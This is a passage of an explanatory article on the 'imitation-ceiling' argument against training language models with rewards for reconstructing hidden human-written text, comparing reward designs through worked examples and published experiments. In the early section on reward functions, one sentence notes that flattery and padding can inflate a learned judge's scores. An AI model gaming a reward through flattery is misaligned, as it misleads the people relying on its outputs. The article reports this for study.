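# The imitation-ceiling argument against rewarding reconstruction of human-written text

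## What rewarding reconstruction means and why critics see a ceiling

Reconstruction training is a family of methods for improving a language model at tasks where nobody can check the answer. The trainer takes a human-written text, hides part of it, asks the model to fill it in, and gives a higher score the closer the result is to what the author wrote. Critics of these methods make the imitation-ceiling argument, which is that rewarding closeness to human writing can at best produce a model that writes as well as those humans did. The objection matters most for essays, research ideas and fiction, where developers have few other scores to train on.

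### From predicting text to earning a reward

Language models are first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. During this stage, called pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over a very large body of text, this produces a model that has learned a good deal but only continues the text it receives. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training, Verma (2026) describes a freshly pretrained model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with more quiz questions, because quiz questions usually come in lists.

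Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. Developers collect prompts with good responses and push up the probability of each response. For a prompt x and a response y made of m tokens, the model's probability for the whole response is a product over its tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₘ | x, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)

Fine-tuning maximises the logarithm of this quantity, averaged over the examples. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* that the procedure reaches its optimum when the model's distribution over responses matches that of the training data. No step measures whether a response is good. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) defines imitation learning in general as learning from an expert's behaviour without direct access to a reward.

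In reinforcement learning, researchers call the model the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The policy samples several answers to one prompt, a reward function scores each answer, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. *VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a common version of this to train a policy that writes eight captions per picture. The update weights each caption by its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all eight captions score the same, the weights are zero and the policy learns nothing from that picture. Many recipes also penalize the policy for drifting far from the model it started as.

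When the trainer has a reference answer, *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) defines the aim as choosing the policy that maximises the expected value of R(y, y*), where y is an answer the policy sampled and y* is the reference. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the expert's tokens. Reinforcement learning instead raises the probability of the policy's own tokens when they score well, so the policy can keep a strategy it found by chance, even if no demonstration contains it.

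### Making an answer out of a hidden passage

All of this needs a reward function. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the final number with the known result. For software, a program runs the tests. These are outcome rewards, which depend on whether the answer works, not on whether it matches what a person wrote. Essays, research ideas and stories are hard to check this way, because two good essays on one question can reach opposite conclusions, a research idea may take months of laboratory work to test, and a story can end well in many ways. *Soft-SVeRL* raises the same difficulty for much simpler instructions, where a response can meet some requirements and miss others, so a single right-or-wrong check is too coarse. Developers can train a model to predict human taste and use it as the judge, but Verma warns that flattery and padding can inflate its scores.

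Hiding part of a text is one way around the problem. A finished text can be interrupted at many points, and at each one the answer to what comes next already exists. *Golden Goose* (2026) applies the idea in its strictest form. A language model identifies key reasoning steps in material such as science textbooks, masks them, and writes plausible wrong alternatives. The policy then chooses from a list of options, so a program can check its answer. The method produced more than 0.7 million tasks from text that earlier datasets of this kind had mostly left out, and training on them further improved models that had stopped improving on the existing data. Multiple choice suits essays poorly, however, because the task is to write. The policy has to compose the missing passage, and the training method needs a way to measure how much the result differs from the author's version.

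In an invented example, a local newspaper prints an essay against closing a small branch library. The author concedes that loans have fallen, sets out what the council expects to save, and describes the bus journey to the next branch. The essay ends by arguing that the library is the only heated room in town where people can sit all day without buying anything, so closing it will send them to the hospital's waiting room. The trainer removes this final passage and uses it as the reference. The policy gets everything before it and an instruction to finish the argument.

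The policy first writes out its reasoning in working notes, where it might observe that the essay has already given up on loan figures, so the ending must rest on some other use of the building. It then writes the ending, and over four attempts it produces four of them. In one it restates the point about the heated room, in another it turns to children's reading, and in a third it only sums up. In the last it goes back to the council's figures and points out that most of the saving is rent, which the council must keep paying for nine years under its lease whether the library opens or not.

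In this example, the judge is a second language model with access to the reference, which the policy never has. It scores each ending out of ten for how closely its meaning matches the reference. The scores are 9, 4, 2 and 3, with a mean of 4.5, so the update makes the heated-room ending more likely and the other three less likely. One of those three is the lease argument, which a councillor would probably find the hardest of the four to answer.

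Designers have built the score in three ways, each of which favours a different answer most. A likelihood reward is the probability, or log probability, that a model assigns to the reference, often after the policy has written out its reasoning. A similarity reward comes from a judge that compares the meaning of the policy's answer with that of the reference, as in the library case. The third kind rewards the policy for text that a judge cannot distinguish from the author's. Chen and colleagues built self-play fine-tuning on this principle, using one model as both policy and judge and aiming for it to become unable to distinguish its own responses from human ones.

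### The argument and its three readings

The case against reconstruction rewards needs only two premises and a conclusion.

1. The score peaks at the author's text. No answer earns more than one that matches the reference.
2. Training moves the policy towards the peak.
3. So the policy ends up no better than the authors.

Premise 2 comes close to describing reinforcement learning that works. It also blocks an easy answer to the critics, which is that reinforcement learning lets a model surpass its demonstrator. People often say this, and Verma agrees, but adds that the model's new limit is "what the reward can recognize as good". A reward based on software tests leaves the model a lot of room to improve, whereas a reward for closeness to a hidden passage makes the passage itself the standard. A critic can therefore accept the whole case for reinforcement learning and still hold that rewarding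 reconstruction loses its advantage.

The step to the conclusion is weaker, because premise 1 is about a number while the conclusion is about writing, or perhaps ability. A critic might mean at least three things by that conclusion.

The weakest ceiling is on the score, meaning that no answer gets a higher reward than the author's own. In the library case, the heated-room passage would earn the maximum, ten out of ten. Whether this ceiling exists depends on how the reward was designed. It is harmless on its own, since every exam has a maximum mark and the people who reach it differ a good deal in what they can do.

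A ceiling on output quality is a stronger claim. It means that the trained policy's answers are no better than the human-written originals, as judged by a reader who cares about the quality of an essay and not how closely it matches the original. To infer this from the score, a critic has to add that the policy gets close to the peak and that departures from the peak usually make the writing worse. Neither is obvious, because the policy has to guess at a passage it has never seen, and a policy that has practised guessing across thousands of authors need not write like any one of them. If the ceiling on quality is real, however, training should also make a policy worse when it already writes better than its references, as happened on a small scale with the lease argument.

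The strongest claim is that reconstruction puts a ceiling on skill, so any ability the policy acquires from it cannot exceed the authors' ability, even on tasks with no reference. Somebody who spent years guessing how good essayists finish their arguments might learn to find the flaw in a council's accounts, or might learn little more than the essayists' manner. Verma describes a case from plain fine-tuning in which the training data held thousands of examples of people who searched, found the results thin, and searched again with a better query. The resulting model ran one search on a real question, got mediocre results and answered anyway. It had learned what searching looks like but fell well short of the people it imitated, so a ceiling at the authors' level doesn't guarantee that a model will reach that level.

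Defenders of reconstruction have three replies. They can choose better reference texts, which would raise the ceiling. They can claim that accurate prediction requires modelling the author's reasoning, in which case the model may learn more skill than the score measures. Or they can add other rewards, so that reproducing the author's text no longer earns the highest total reward.

### Who has made the argument

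Lu and colleagues, who use the phrase "imitation ceiling", give the version of the argument closest to the numbered premises. They treat a caption as a set of facts about a picture. A similarity reward is highest when the policy's caption states exactly the facts in the reference, so a reference with m correct facts caps the policy at m correct facts, and any error in the reference becomes part of the target. They write that a weak reference "yields a weak policy by construction", which moves from the score to output quality in a single step. Their references were written by a model rather than by people, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that.

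One of Lu and colleagues' own experiments seems to conflict with the ceiling argument. They designed a reward in which the judge also sees the picture and can use it to overrule the reference, and they credit this design with breaking the ceiling. As a check, they retrained the policy with a judge that could only compare the policy's caption with the reference. The references in that run were captions by the untrained model, so on a strict reading of the argument the policy should not have improved. Its average on CapMAS, a captioning benchmark, rose from 77.91 to 81.04, compared with 81.52 when the judge could see the picture. This is probably because the judge scored captions for correctness, completeness and text quality, and had no reason to penalize harmless extra detail. The reward from such a judge does not peak at the reference, so premise 1 fails. This was one training run in one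 domain, but it is enough reason to check where each reward peaks.

Chen and colleagues made the point earlier about their own method. In self-play fine-tuning, a model learns to tell human responses from those its previous version wrote, and the improved model then supplies the responses for the next round. They prove that the process reaches its optimum only when the model's distribution matches the human data, and in their limitations section they acknowledge that a fixed human distribution "inherently imposes a ceiling" on performance. This is the output-quality reading. Their model could still improve below that ceiling. Its average on a public set of benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, on data where further ordinary fine-tuning had stalled or made the model worse.

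Verma (2026) likewise asserts that supervised imitation can at most make a model as good as whoever supplied the examples. The claim covers only supervised imitation.

It was Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, who turned this expectation into a theorem, in order to find out where it stops holding. Suppose k experts f₁ … f_k label the data in equal shares. A learner that matches the data perfectly ends up with the average of their distributions. Expected quality R is linear in those probabilities, so

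R(learner) = (1/k) · [R(f₁) + … + R(f_k)] ≤ max R(fᵢ)

A perfect imitator does only as well as the average expert behind its data, which is a lower ceiling than the critics' claim that it can't beat the best one. The proof applies to a policy that samples from the exact average of the experts' distributions. Zhang and colleagues also show that a model that favours its most probable answers can outperform every expert in the data, which they call transcendence.

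In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two of the best-known researchers in reinforcement learning, argue more broadly that imitating humans "in isolation has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important topics. They contrast imitation with AlphaProof, a system that started from about a hundred thousand human-made formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proof checker. The essay's most quoted phrase, an "impenetrable ceiling", refers instead to rewards from human prejudgement, where an expert rates an action without observing its consequences. Silver and Sutton say this "usually" leads to a ceiling because the agent cannot discover strategies the expert undervalues. The argument also applies fairly well to reconstruction, since comparing an ending with a stored passage also doesn't show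 what the ending would achieve.

The skill reading appears later in the essay, where Silver and Sutton warn that an agent that learns to match expert answers may also adopt the experts' flawed methods of thought. They imagine an agent that learned from the experts of 5,000 years ago and so reasoned about physical problems in terms of spirits. The methods they want to leave behind include reinforcing steps of thinking that match human examples, which is very close to reconstruction training.

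Silver and Sutton have both kept to this position. Silver founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build systems that learn beyond the limits of human-generated data, according to Sovereign AI (2026), a British investor in the company. The company is evidence only of his conviction. Sutton stated the claim without hedges in a speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 17 July 2026, reported by 金 (2026) in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He argued that moving knowledge from people to machines by expert fine-tuning and next-word prediction has reached its limit and cannot generate new knowledge. This is the strongest form of the claim that skill has a ceiling. Part of his reasoning was that language models have no goal and no reward, and so have no measure of whether they are doing well. That objection does not apply to reconstruction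 training, which does supply a reward, but the reward still comes from text that people have already written.

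## Which answer each reconstruction reward scores highest

Premise 1 of the ceiling argument is that no answer earns more reward than one that matches the reference. Reconstruction rewards are designed so that this is nearly true for a single known reference. But the policy is given only the opening of the text, which different authors would have finished in different ways. Over many texts, training therefore favours the answer that scores best on average across the possible endings, and that answer can be quite different from any one of them.

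### An example with four endings

Suppose that, of the authors who reach a certain point in an essay, 50% write ending A, 30% write B and 20% write C. A careful reader rates these endings 5, 6 and 9 out of 10. No author writes ending D, which is like the lease argument in the library example, but the same reader would rate it 10. A judge that compares meanings gives two identical endings a score of 1 and two unrelated endings a score of 0. All the numbers are invented.

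| Ending | Share of authors | Quality | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Here p(y) is the share of authors who write ending y, and q(y) is the probability that the policy writes y. The policy completes this opening repeatedly, each time with a different author's ending hidden. The best policy under a given reward has the highest average score.

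A real collection of texts usually contains each opening only once, so a policy could also score perfectly on its training texts by memorizing them. The derivations below concern texts the policy has not seen, where it can at best know how authors in general would continue the opening.

### Likelihood rewards favour the authors' own mix

Under a likelihood reward, the policy earns log q(y) when the hidden ending is y. Its average score splits into two parts:

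Σ p(y) log q(y) = −H(p) − KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the authors' endings, −Σ p(y) log p(y), which measures how unpredictable authors are after this opening. Its average over openings is called the conditional entropy. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the authors'. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The policy can change only the KL term, so it does best by setting q equal to p. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) derives the same optimum for supervised fine-tuning from the same divergence.

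In the example, H(p) is 1.03 using natural logarithms, so no policy can have an average score above −1.03. The policy that reaches this score writes A, B and C as often as the authors do, and its mean quality is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.1. If it instead writes D one time in ten and the other endings proportionally less, its mean quality rises to 6.49 but its average score falls to −1.14, because giving probability to D leaves less for the endings that authors do write.

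Written-out reasoning does not lift this limit. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, study a reward in which the policy first writes notes z and then earns log q(y | z), the log probability it gives the reference after reading its own notes. The policy need not write an ending of its own at all, so nobody ever scores one. Since the logarithm is a concave function, the average of several logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality):

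E_z[log q(y | z)] ≤ log E_z[q(y | z)]

The right-hand side is the log probability of the ending y once we average over everything the policy might write in its notes. That is an ordinary prediction, so its average over authors cannot exceed −H(p) either. The proof requires that the policy writes its notes without seeing the reference, as it does here. Good notes can bring the policy closer to this limit by helping it work out what authors would write, but they cannot change it.

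Because of the inequality, the reward is higher for notes that keep every likely ending open than for notes that choose one. This matters for essays because a writer usually has to choose. For example, if the policy writes two kinds of notes equally often, one kind might give A a probability of 0.9 and B and C 0.05 each, while the other gives A 0.1, B 0.55 and C 0.35. Over many attempts the endings appear in exactly the authors' proportions, but the average reward is −1.55, well below −1.03.

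### Exact match favours the most common answer

Without the logarithm, the best policy changes to one that always writes A. If the reward is 1 for matching the reference exactly and 0 otherwise, its average is Σ p(y) q(y). This is an average of the authors' shares (0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0) weighted by the policy's probabilities, so it is highest when the policy puts all its probability on the answer with the largest share. Always writing A scores 0.5 and has a quality of 5, whereas the policy that matches the authors scores 0.38.

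A method called VeriFree rewards the probability of the reference, given the policy's notes. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that this is the same in expectation as sampling an answer and checking for an exact match. The policy therefore scores highest by always giving the answer that human writers give most often. If the reward were the logarithm of the probability instead, the policy would score highest by giving each answer as often as human writers do.

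They trained a Llama model with three billion parameters on mathematics problems, once with each reward. When the model sampled its answers, the version trained on plain probability got 41.4% right and the version trained on log probability got 34.7%. When each took its most probable token at every step, the gap nearly closed, at 44.2% and 43.3%. The log-probability model gave correct answers much higher probability, with a perplexity of 2.2 against 7.1 (perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token). This fits the algebra, since a model that spreads its probability over all the plausible answers will often sample a wrong one. That is a disadvantage here because each problem has one right answer, but it might not be for essays.

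Plain probability also fails on long passages because it becomes too small for the policy to learn from. If every token in a 200-token passage has a probability of one half, the whole passage has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰. The log probability is about −139, which is usable. For this reason, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of training methods, calls log-probability rewards generally more practical for long references.

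*RLPR* (2025) instead rewards the mean of the individual token probabilities, because their product reacts too strongly to small variations such as synonyms. At each position this mean is again linear in the policy's probabilities, so apart from a weighting for length it favours the most common next token. The survey also lists NOVER, which ranks a group of notes by how easy each makes it to predict the reference, and Direct Reasoning Optimization, which gives more weight to the reference tokens whose probability varies most from one set of notes to another. These designs change which words the policy learns most from, but they still compute the reward on the author's words, so D gets no reward under any of them.

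### Similarity favours the middle

A similarity reward does depend on the ending the policy writes. Each ending's average score is its similarity to each human ending, weighted by the share of authors who wrote that ending. For A this gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.70. B scores 0.72, C 0.43 and D 0.31. The policy gets the highest average score by always writing B, which has a quality of 6, while D, the best of the four endings, scores lowest.

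B beats the more common A because it has something in common with every ending. An ending outside the table could score higher still. One that blended A and B, with similarities of 0.8 to each of them and 0.5 to C, would average 0.74 although no author writes it. So the policy can score well under this reward with text nobody has written, but the reward pulls it towards the middle of what people write. Whether that is good depends on the material. The middle may well be more accurate than most authors when each makes different mistakes about the same facts, but it leaves out the strong argument if only one author in five has found it.

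Individual updates are noisier than these averages. One time in five, the hidden ending is C, so D scores 0.6 and A only 0.1, and training moves the policy from A towards D. The updates from the other four fifths outweigh this. All of this also assumes that the judge deducts marks for every departure from the reference, which the judge in the captioning experiment by Lu and colleagues did not do.

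A penalty for drifting from the starting model changes the optimum. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, derive the best policy for any reward R when the penalty has strength β:

q(y) ∝ q₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

Here q₀ is the starting model. Suppose it writes A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives a mean quality of 6.6, already better than the authors' 6.1. With the similarity reward and β = 0.1, the best policy writes A 51% of the time, B 47%, C 2% and D less than 0.3%, and mean quality drops to about 5.6. A much stronger penalty, β = 1, still lowers mean quality, but only to 6.4. The ceiling argument is most convincing in this case, because a policy that started out better than its references became worse by training on them.

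### Passing for the author

In the remaining design, a judge has to tell the policy's endings from the authors', and the policy earns more the more its endings look like theirs. If the judge sees equal numbers of each, the most accurate probability it can give that an author wrote ending y is

p(y) / (p(y) + q(y))

The starting policy is the same, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for A, B, C and D. The judge gives A a 0.56 probability of being human-written, B and C 0.5 each, and D zero. No author writes D, so the judge always identifies it as the policy's, whether the ending is clumsy or visibly better than the human ones.

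Rare endings do better here than under exact match or similarity. If the policy wrote C only one time in ten, the judge would give C 0.67, and the policy would gain by writing it more often. If it wrote C half the time, the score would fall to 0.29. The policy stops gaining from such changes only when it writes each ending exactly as often as authors do, and then the judge can only guess. Mean quality is 6.1, as under the likelihood reward.

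Cai and colleagues ran into this guessing in practice. As their policy approached the experts, the judge's verdicts became nearly random and training became unstable. In their final method, RARO, the judge compares an expert's answer with the policy's and may declare a tie. It still gets its full reward only for picking out the expert, so in the long run D gets no extra reward for being better. This depends on the judge having learned its task well, because a judge with less training that simply picked the better piece of writing would reward D.

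Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, analyse self-play fine-tuning as a game of this kind. They show that the original method minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the expert, a linear variant minimises total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability), and their own version minimises a chi-squared distance. Each of these is zero only when the two distributions match. They also recognise the case of ending D, where the human response to some prompts is no better than the model's, or partly worse, and they describe the resulting signal as ambiguous or misspecified. Their remedy keeps the reward within fixed bounds, which makes training more stable but leaves the expert's distribution as the target.

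Chen and colleagues have a formula for how fast self-play moves. If training in each round succeeds completely and the model can represent the result, the next policy is

q_next(y) ∝ q(y) · (p(y)/q(y))^(1/λ)

where λ controls the size of the step. Since p(D) is zero, D disappears after one round, whatever the value of λ. Real training is less exact, and D would probably just become rarer.

### Why an exact imitator cannot beat the best expert

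Two of the four designs, the likelihood reward and the judge that tells policy from author, lead to a policy that matches its authors, so the theorem by Zhang and colleagues applies to both: such a policy is only as good as the average expert. The theorem, their Proposition 1, needs these assumptions:

1. All k experts answer questions from the same pool, and an expert drawn at random, with equal chances, answers each one. Nobody gets more of the questions they are good at.
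2. The learner has unlimited data and can represent any distribution.
3. The user samples answers from the learner's distribution as it is, without favouring the more probable ones.
4. Each answer to each question has a fixed quality r(x, y).

Let fᵢ(y | x) be the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x. The learner copies the average of these probabilities, for the same reason as under the likelihood reward. Its expected quality on question x is each answer's quality times the probability of that answer, summed over the answers:

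Σ_y [(1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x)] · r(x, y) = (1/k) Σᵢ [Σ_y fᵢ(y | x) · r(x, y)]

The right-hand side has the same terms, summed in a different order. Each square bracket there is one expert's expected quality. The equality holds for every question, and therefore for any set of test questions, and an average of the experts' expected qualities cannot exceed the highest of them.

Two different groups of ten authors could produce the same data on the four endings, and therefore the same learner, with a mean quality of 6.1. In the first group, five authors always write A, three always write B and two always write C. The two best authors then average 9, well above the learner. In the second group, each author writes A, B and C in the proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so every author averages 6.1 and the learner equals the best of them. An imitator described as "no better than the best author" may therefore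 be much worse than that author or just as good, depending on how much the authors differ from one another.

The result may not hold if an assumption is dropped. Zhang and colleagues note that a learner might beat every expert if the mix of experts varied with the question, but leave that case open. The assumption about sampling matters more in practice. Two of their three chess models earned a higher rating than any player in their data by favouring the most probable moves, though the third did not. In the essay example, the same method gives a worse result, because the most probable ending is A, with a quality of 5.

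The proposition also does not cover exact match or similarity rewards, whose best policies are not mixtures of authors. If A had a quality of 9 and C a quality of 5, a policy trained on exact match would always write A, with a quality of 9, while an exact imitator would average 7.3. A policy that always gives the majority's answer does better than the average author when the majority is right.

### What reconstruction adds to pretraining

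Pretraining already leads towards the authors' distribution, so it isn't obvious why anyone would use reinforcement learning to get there. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, make the comparison exact. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy, which is the negative log probability of the token that actually came next, x_t. A policy gradient, the usual update in reinforcement learning, samples an action, finds the change to the model that would make that action more likely, and multiplies this change by the reward. Writing π(a) for the probability of token a and ∇ for the direction of steepest increase, they use the identity ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇log π(a) to turn the pretraining update into a policy gradient:

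∇log π(x_t) = Σ_a π(a) · [1(a = x_t) / π(a)] · ∇log π(a)

The term 1(a = x_t) equals 1 for the actual next token and 0 for every other token, and the whole expression in square brackets is the reward. So pretraining is a form of reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, where the reward for an exact match is 1 divided by the policy's probability of choosing that token. Wrong tokens get zero reward, and they become less likely only because the probabilities have to add up to 1.

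Pretraining doesn't settle on the most common answer because its reward is divided by the policy's probability of the answer. If each of the four endings is a single token, ending y receives an average reward of p(y)/q(y), where p(y) is how often human authors write y and q(y) is how often the policy does. When the policy matches the authors, A, B and C each receive 1, so the reward doesn't favor any of them. If the policy writes C half as often as authors do, C receives 2 and becomes more likely. Under plain exact match, A, B and C receive average rewards of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 whatever the policy does, so A always becomes more likely.

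For a log-probability reward with notes, Kwiatkowski and colleagues give an update with two terms, where y* is the reference:

E_z[ log q(y* | z) · ∇log q(z) + ∇log q(y* | z) ]

The right term is ordinary fine-tuning on the author's words, with the policy's notes placed in front of them. The left term is new, and makes notes more likely when they made the reference easier to predict. Without notes, the left term vanishes and only ordinary fine-tuning remains. Wu and colleagues similarly observe that rewarding next-token prediction without intermediate reasoning is analogous to standard pretraining.

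Reconstruction therefore adds practice on the model's own reasoning. There are no reference notes to imitate, so the policy's notes are scored only on how much they help with the prediction. In the library example, the observation that the author has given up on loan figures would earn reward because it makes the heated-room ending more probable. With a similarity reward, or a judge that distinguishes the policy's text from the author's, the policy also writes the ending, so it learns from continuing its own sentences, as it will have to in use. In pretraining it only continues an author's sentences.

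The extra practice can disappear, however. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also trained models on long answers, including mathematical proofs, and the notes became much shorter. On the proofs, a Qwen model's notes shrank from about 226 tokens to about 5, the length of the formatting alone. The model then predicted the references exactly as well as plain fine-tuning did. Forcing the notes to stay long made the predictions worse. The researchers trace the initial shrinkage to the untrained model, in which longer notes went with a lower probability for the reference, but they can't fully explain why the notes never grew longer again.

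The penalty for settling on one ending, which follows from Jensen's inequality, may be part of the reason, but it is probably not the main one. A method called JEPO reduces that penalty by averaging the probabilities from several sets of notes before taking the logarithm, and its notes also shrank, from 474 tokens to 34 in one run. Kwiatkowski and colleagues add that JEPO's developers trained for about ten times as long and eventually overtook fine-tuning on long answers. In shorter runs, a likelihood reward on long texts may amount to fine-tuning that takes more compute.

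### A graded reward that still peaks at the reference

Designers have tried to make exact match less strict without bringing in a separate judge. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, begin with the question of whether quantum physics is deterministic, for which the reference answer is "No". Exact match gives nothing to a policy that answers in a full sentence that quantum physics is not deterministic. Their reward takes the lines of reasoning that lead the policy to its answer a and measures how likely the same reasoning was to lead to the reference a*:

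ρ(a, a*) = E[ q(a* | z) ], averaged over notes z that lead to a

In practice they sample 16 solutions, weight each one by the probability it gives to a, and take the weighted average of the probabilities the solutions give to a*. One of their training questions is how many positive multiples of 7 below 1,000 end in the digit 3. The reference answer is 14. An answer of 14 earned 0.752, 13 earned 0.313, and 94 earned 0.00004.

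The reward reaches its maximum of 1 only when the answer matches the reference and every line of reasoning that could have produced that answer is certain to lead to it. The correct answer of 14 earned less than 1 because the policy was still unsure. Xiao and colleagues prove that the reward, averaged over the policy's answers, equals the probability of an exact match. In the essay example, the policy that always writes A therefore again has the highest average reward. However, the update treats each score as a fixed number, so training may take a different path from training on exact match.

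This reward gives partial credit to endings that come from the same reasoning as the reference. For the policy with two kinds of notes, when the hidden reference ending is B, writing B earns 0.51, C earns 0.49 and A earns only 0.10. C scores almost as well as B because the same notes tend to produce both. An ending like D could also earn some credit if it came from notes that might well have led to B. This partial credit cannot raise the average reward over all the policy's answers, which still equals its probability of writing B.

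Xiao and colleagues compared the two rewards by training an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on 50,000 university-level questions from outside mathematics. The model's average over six benchmarks rose from 38.9 to 49.5 with exact match and to 52.3 with the graded reward. The graded reward produced the larger gain even though the two rewards have the same expected value for any given policy, and therefore the same maximum. The benchmarks were mathematics and multiple-choice questions with checkable answers, so the gain was in correctness rather than resemblance to an author.

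The first premise of the ceiling argument therefore holds for these rewards. What authors write determines the highest average score, and a policy cannot raise it by writing something better. But the derivations describe a policy that has already reached its optimum, on openings that authors have finished many times. They don't cover what the policy learns to do in its notes before reaching that optimum, or how well it would then handle a question that no author has answered.

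## Pooling many authors and selecting exceptional ones

One reply to the ceiling argument is to change the text. If reconstruction makes a policy about as good as the people who wrote the text, the trainer can raise the ceiling by choosing different writers. The trainer might use many writers, hoping that together they know more than any one of them, or use only the best. Each approach can work, but it is hard to get the full benefit of both, because a small group of excellent writers may have too little variety for their mistakes to cancel out.

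### How a crowd can beat its best member

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways in which a model trained purely by imitation can outperform everyone it imitates. It can average out its authors' errors, rely on whichever author knows the subject, or combine facts that no single author knew all of. Each way requires something different of the training text.

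They tested all three on invented facts, so that nothing the model had read earlier could help it. About 54,500 facts link some 25,000 fictional people, places and things, such as an invented country and its head of government. The researchers simulated experts who each believed the true version of some facts and a false version of others, and who wrote paragraphs of simple sentences about what they believed. The researchers then trained a language model on these paragraphs and asked it to complete each fact.

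Averaging works when authors make different mistakes. Suppose authors answer a question correctly 40% of the time and give each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. A policy that copies this mix is right 40% of the time, while one that always gives the most common answer is always right.

Now suppose that 40% of authors are still right, but 45% share one error and the other 15% make various other mistakes. The authors and the exact imitator are as accurate as before, but the policy that always gives the most common answer is now always wrong. That policy is right only when the right answer is more common than any single error.

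An exact-match reward pushes the policy towards the most common answer during training. A likelihood reward leads to the authors' own mix, so the push has to come later, when somebody uses the model. The usual way is to lower the temperature τ, a setting that raises each answer's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

q_τ(y) ∝ q(y)^(1/τ)

With the scattered errors, the right answer has a probability of 40% at τ = 1, 73% at τ = 0.5 and 98% at τ = 0.25. Lowering the temperature in the shared-error case instead pushes the right answer's probability toward zero. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that sampling at a low enough temperature beats the best expert if and only if always choosing the most probable answer does.

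In the first experiment by Abreu and colleagues, every expert knew a random 20% of the facts and had false versions of the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts completed over 80% of the facts correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts. On a typical fact, about 20 experts agree on the truth, while the other 80 are spread over many different errors. With only five experts, there is a 33% chance that nobody knows a given fact and a 41% chance that only one does, so the truth usually has no more support than a random mistake.

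The researchers designed these experts to make independent errors. Human authors read the same books and repeat each other's misconceptions, so the simulation shows what averaging can do under very favourable conditions.

### Chess players and their blunders

Zhang and colleagues had earlier found the same effect with real people. They drew on about a billion chess games played on the website Lichess in 2023. They trained three small transformer networks to predict the written record of a game one character at a time, limiting the training games to players rated up to 1000 for one network, 1300 for another and 1500 for the third. They gave the networks no board and no rules. To rate each network, they had it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, and counted a game as lost if the network failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

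At a temperature of 0.001, where a network nearly always plays its most probable move, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform the best players in its data.

The two successes happened because weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and they don't all blunder in the same way. The most common move in a given position is therefore often sound. In 100 games by the 1000-rated network, the lower temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position. Much of the gain came from a small number of positions, where the increase could exceed 5 points. The network also chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

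Lower temperatures also improved the scores of several language models on a reading-comprehension test, so the effect is not confined to chess. But the test used factual questions with short answers, where the most common answer is often right. The effect may not extend to essays, where the most common ending could just be the obvious one.

Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert could not devise. *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?*, a commentary on their paper, likewise treats the result as a way of channelling collective intelligence and not as the first sign of a machine that thinks. On both accounts, the network uses moves that the players in its training data already play. It still plays better than any of them, so the result is a counterexample to the output-quality version of the ceiling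 argument.

### Relying on whoever knows the subject

The proof that an exact imitator cannot beat the best expert assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer each question. Abreu and colleagues drop this assumption, and the imitator can then beat the best expert even without a lower temperature.

Suppose a lawyer and a doctor each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, each scores 60%. If both write equally often about both fields, an exact imitator of their combined text also scores 60%. If instead the lawyer writes nine tenths of the text about law and the doctor nine tenths of the text about medicine, the imitator scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%, which is higher than either author's score.

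For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that an imitator can outperform both only if

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0

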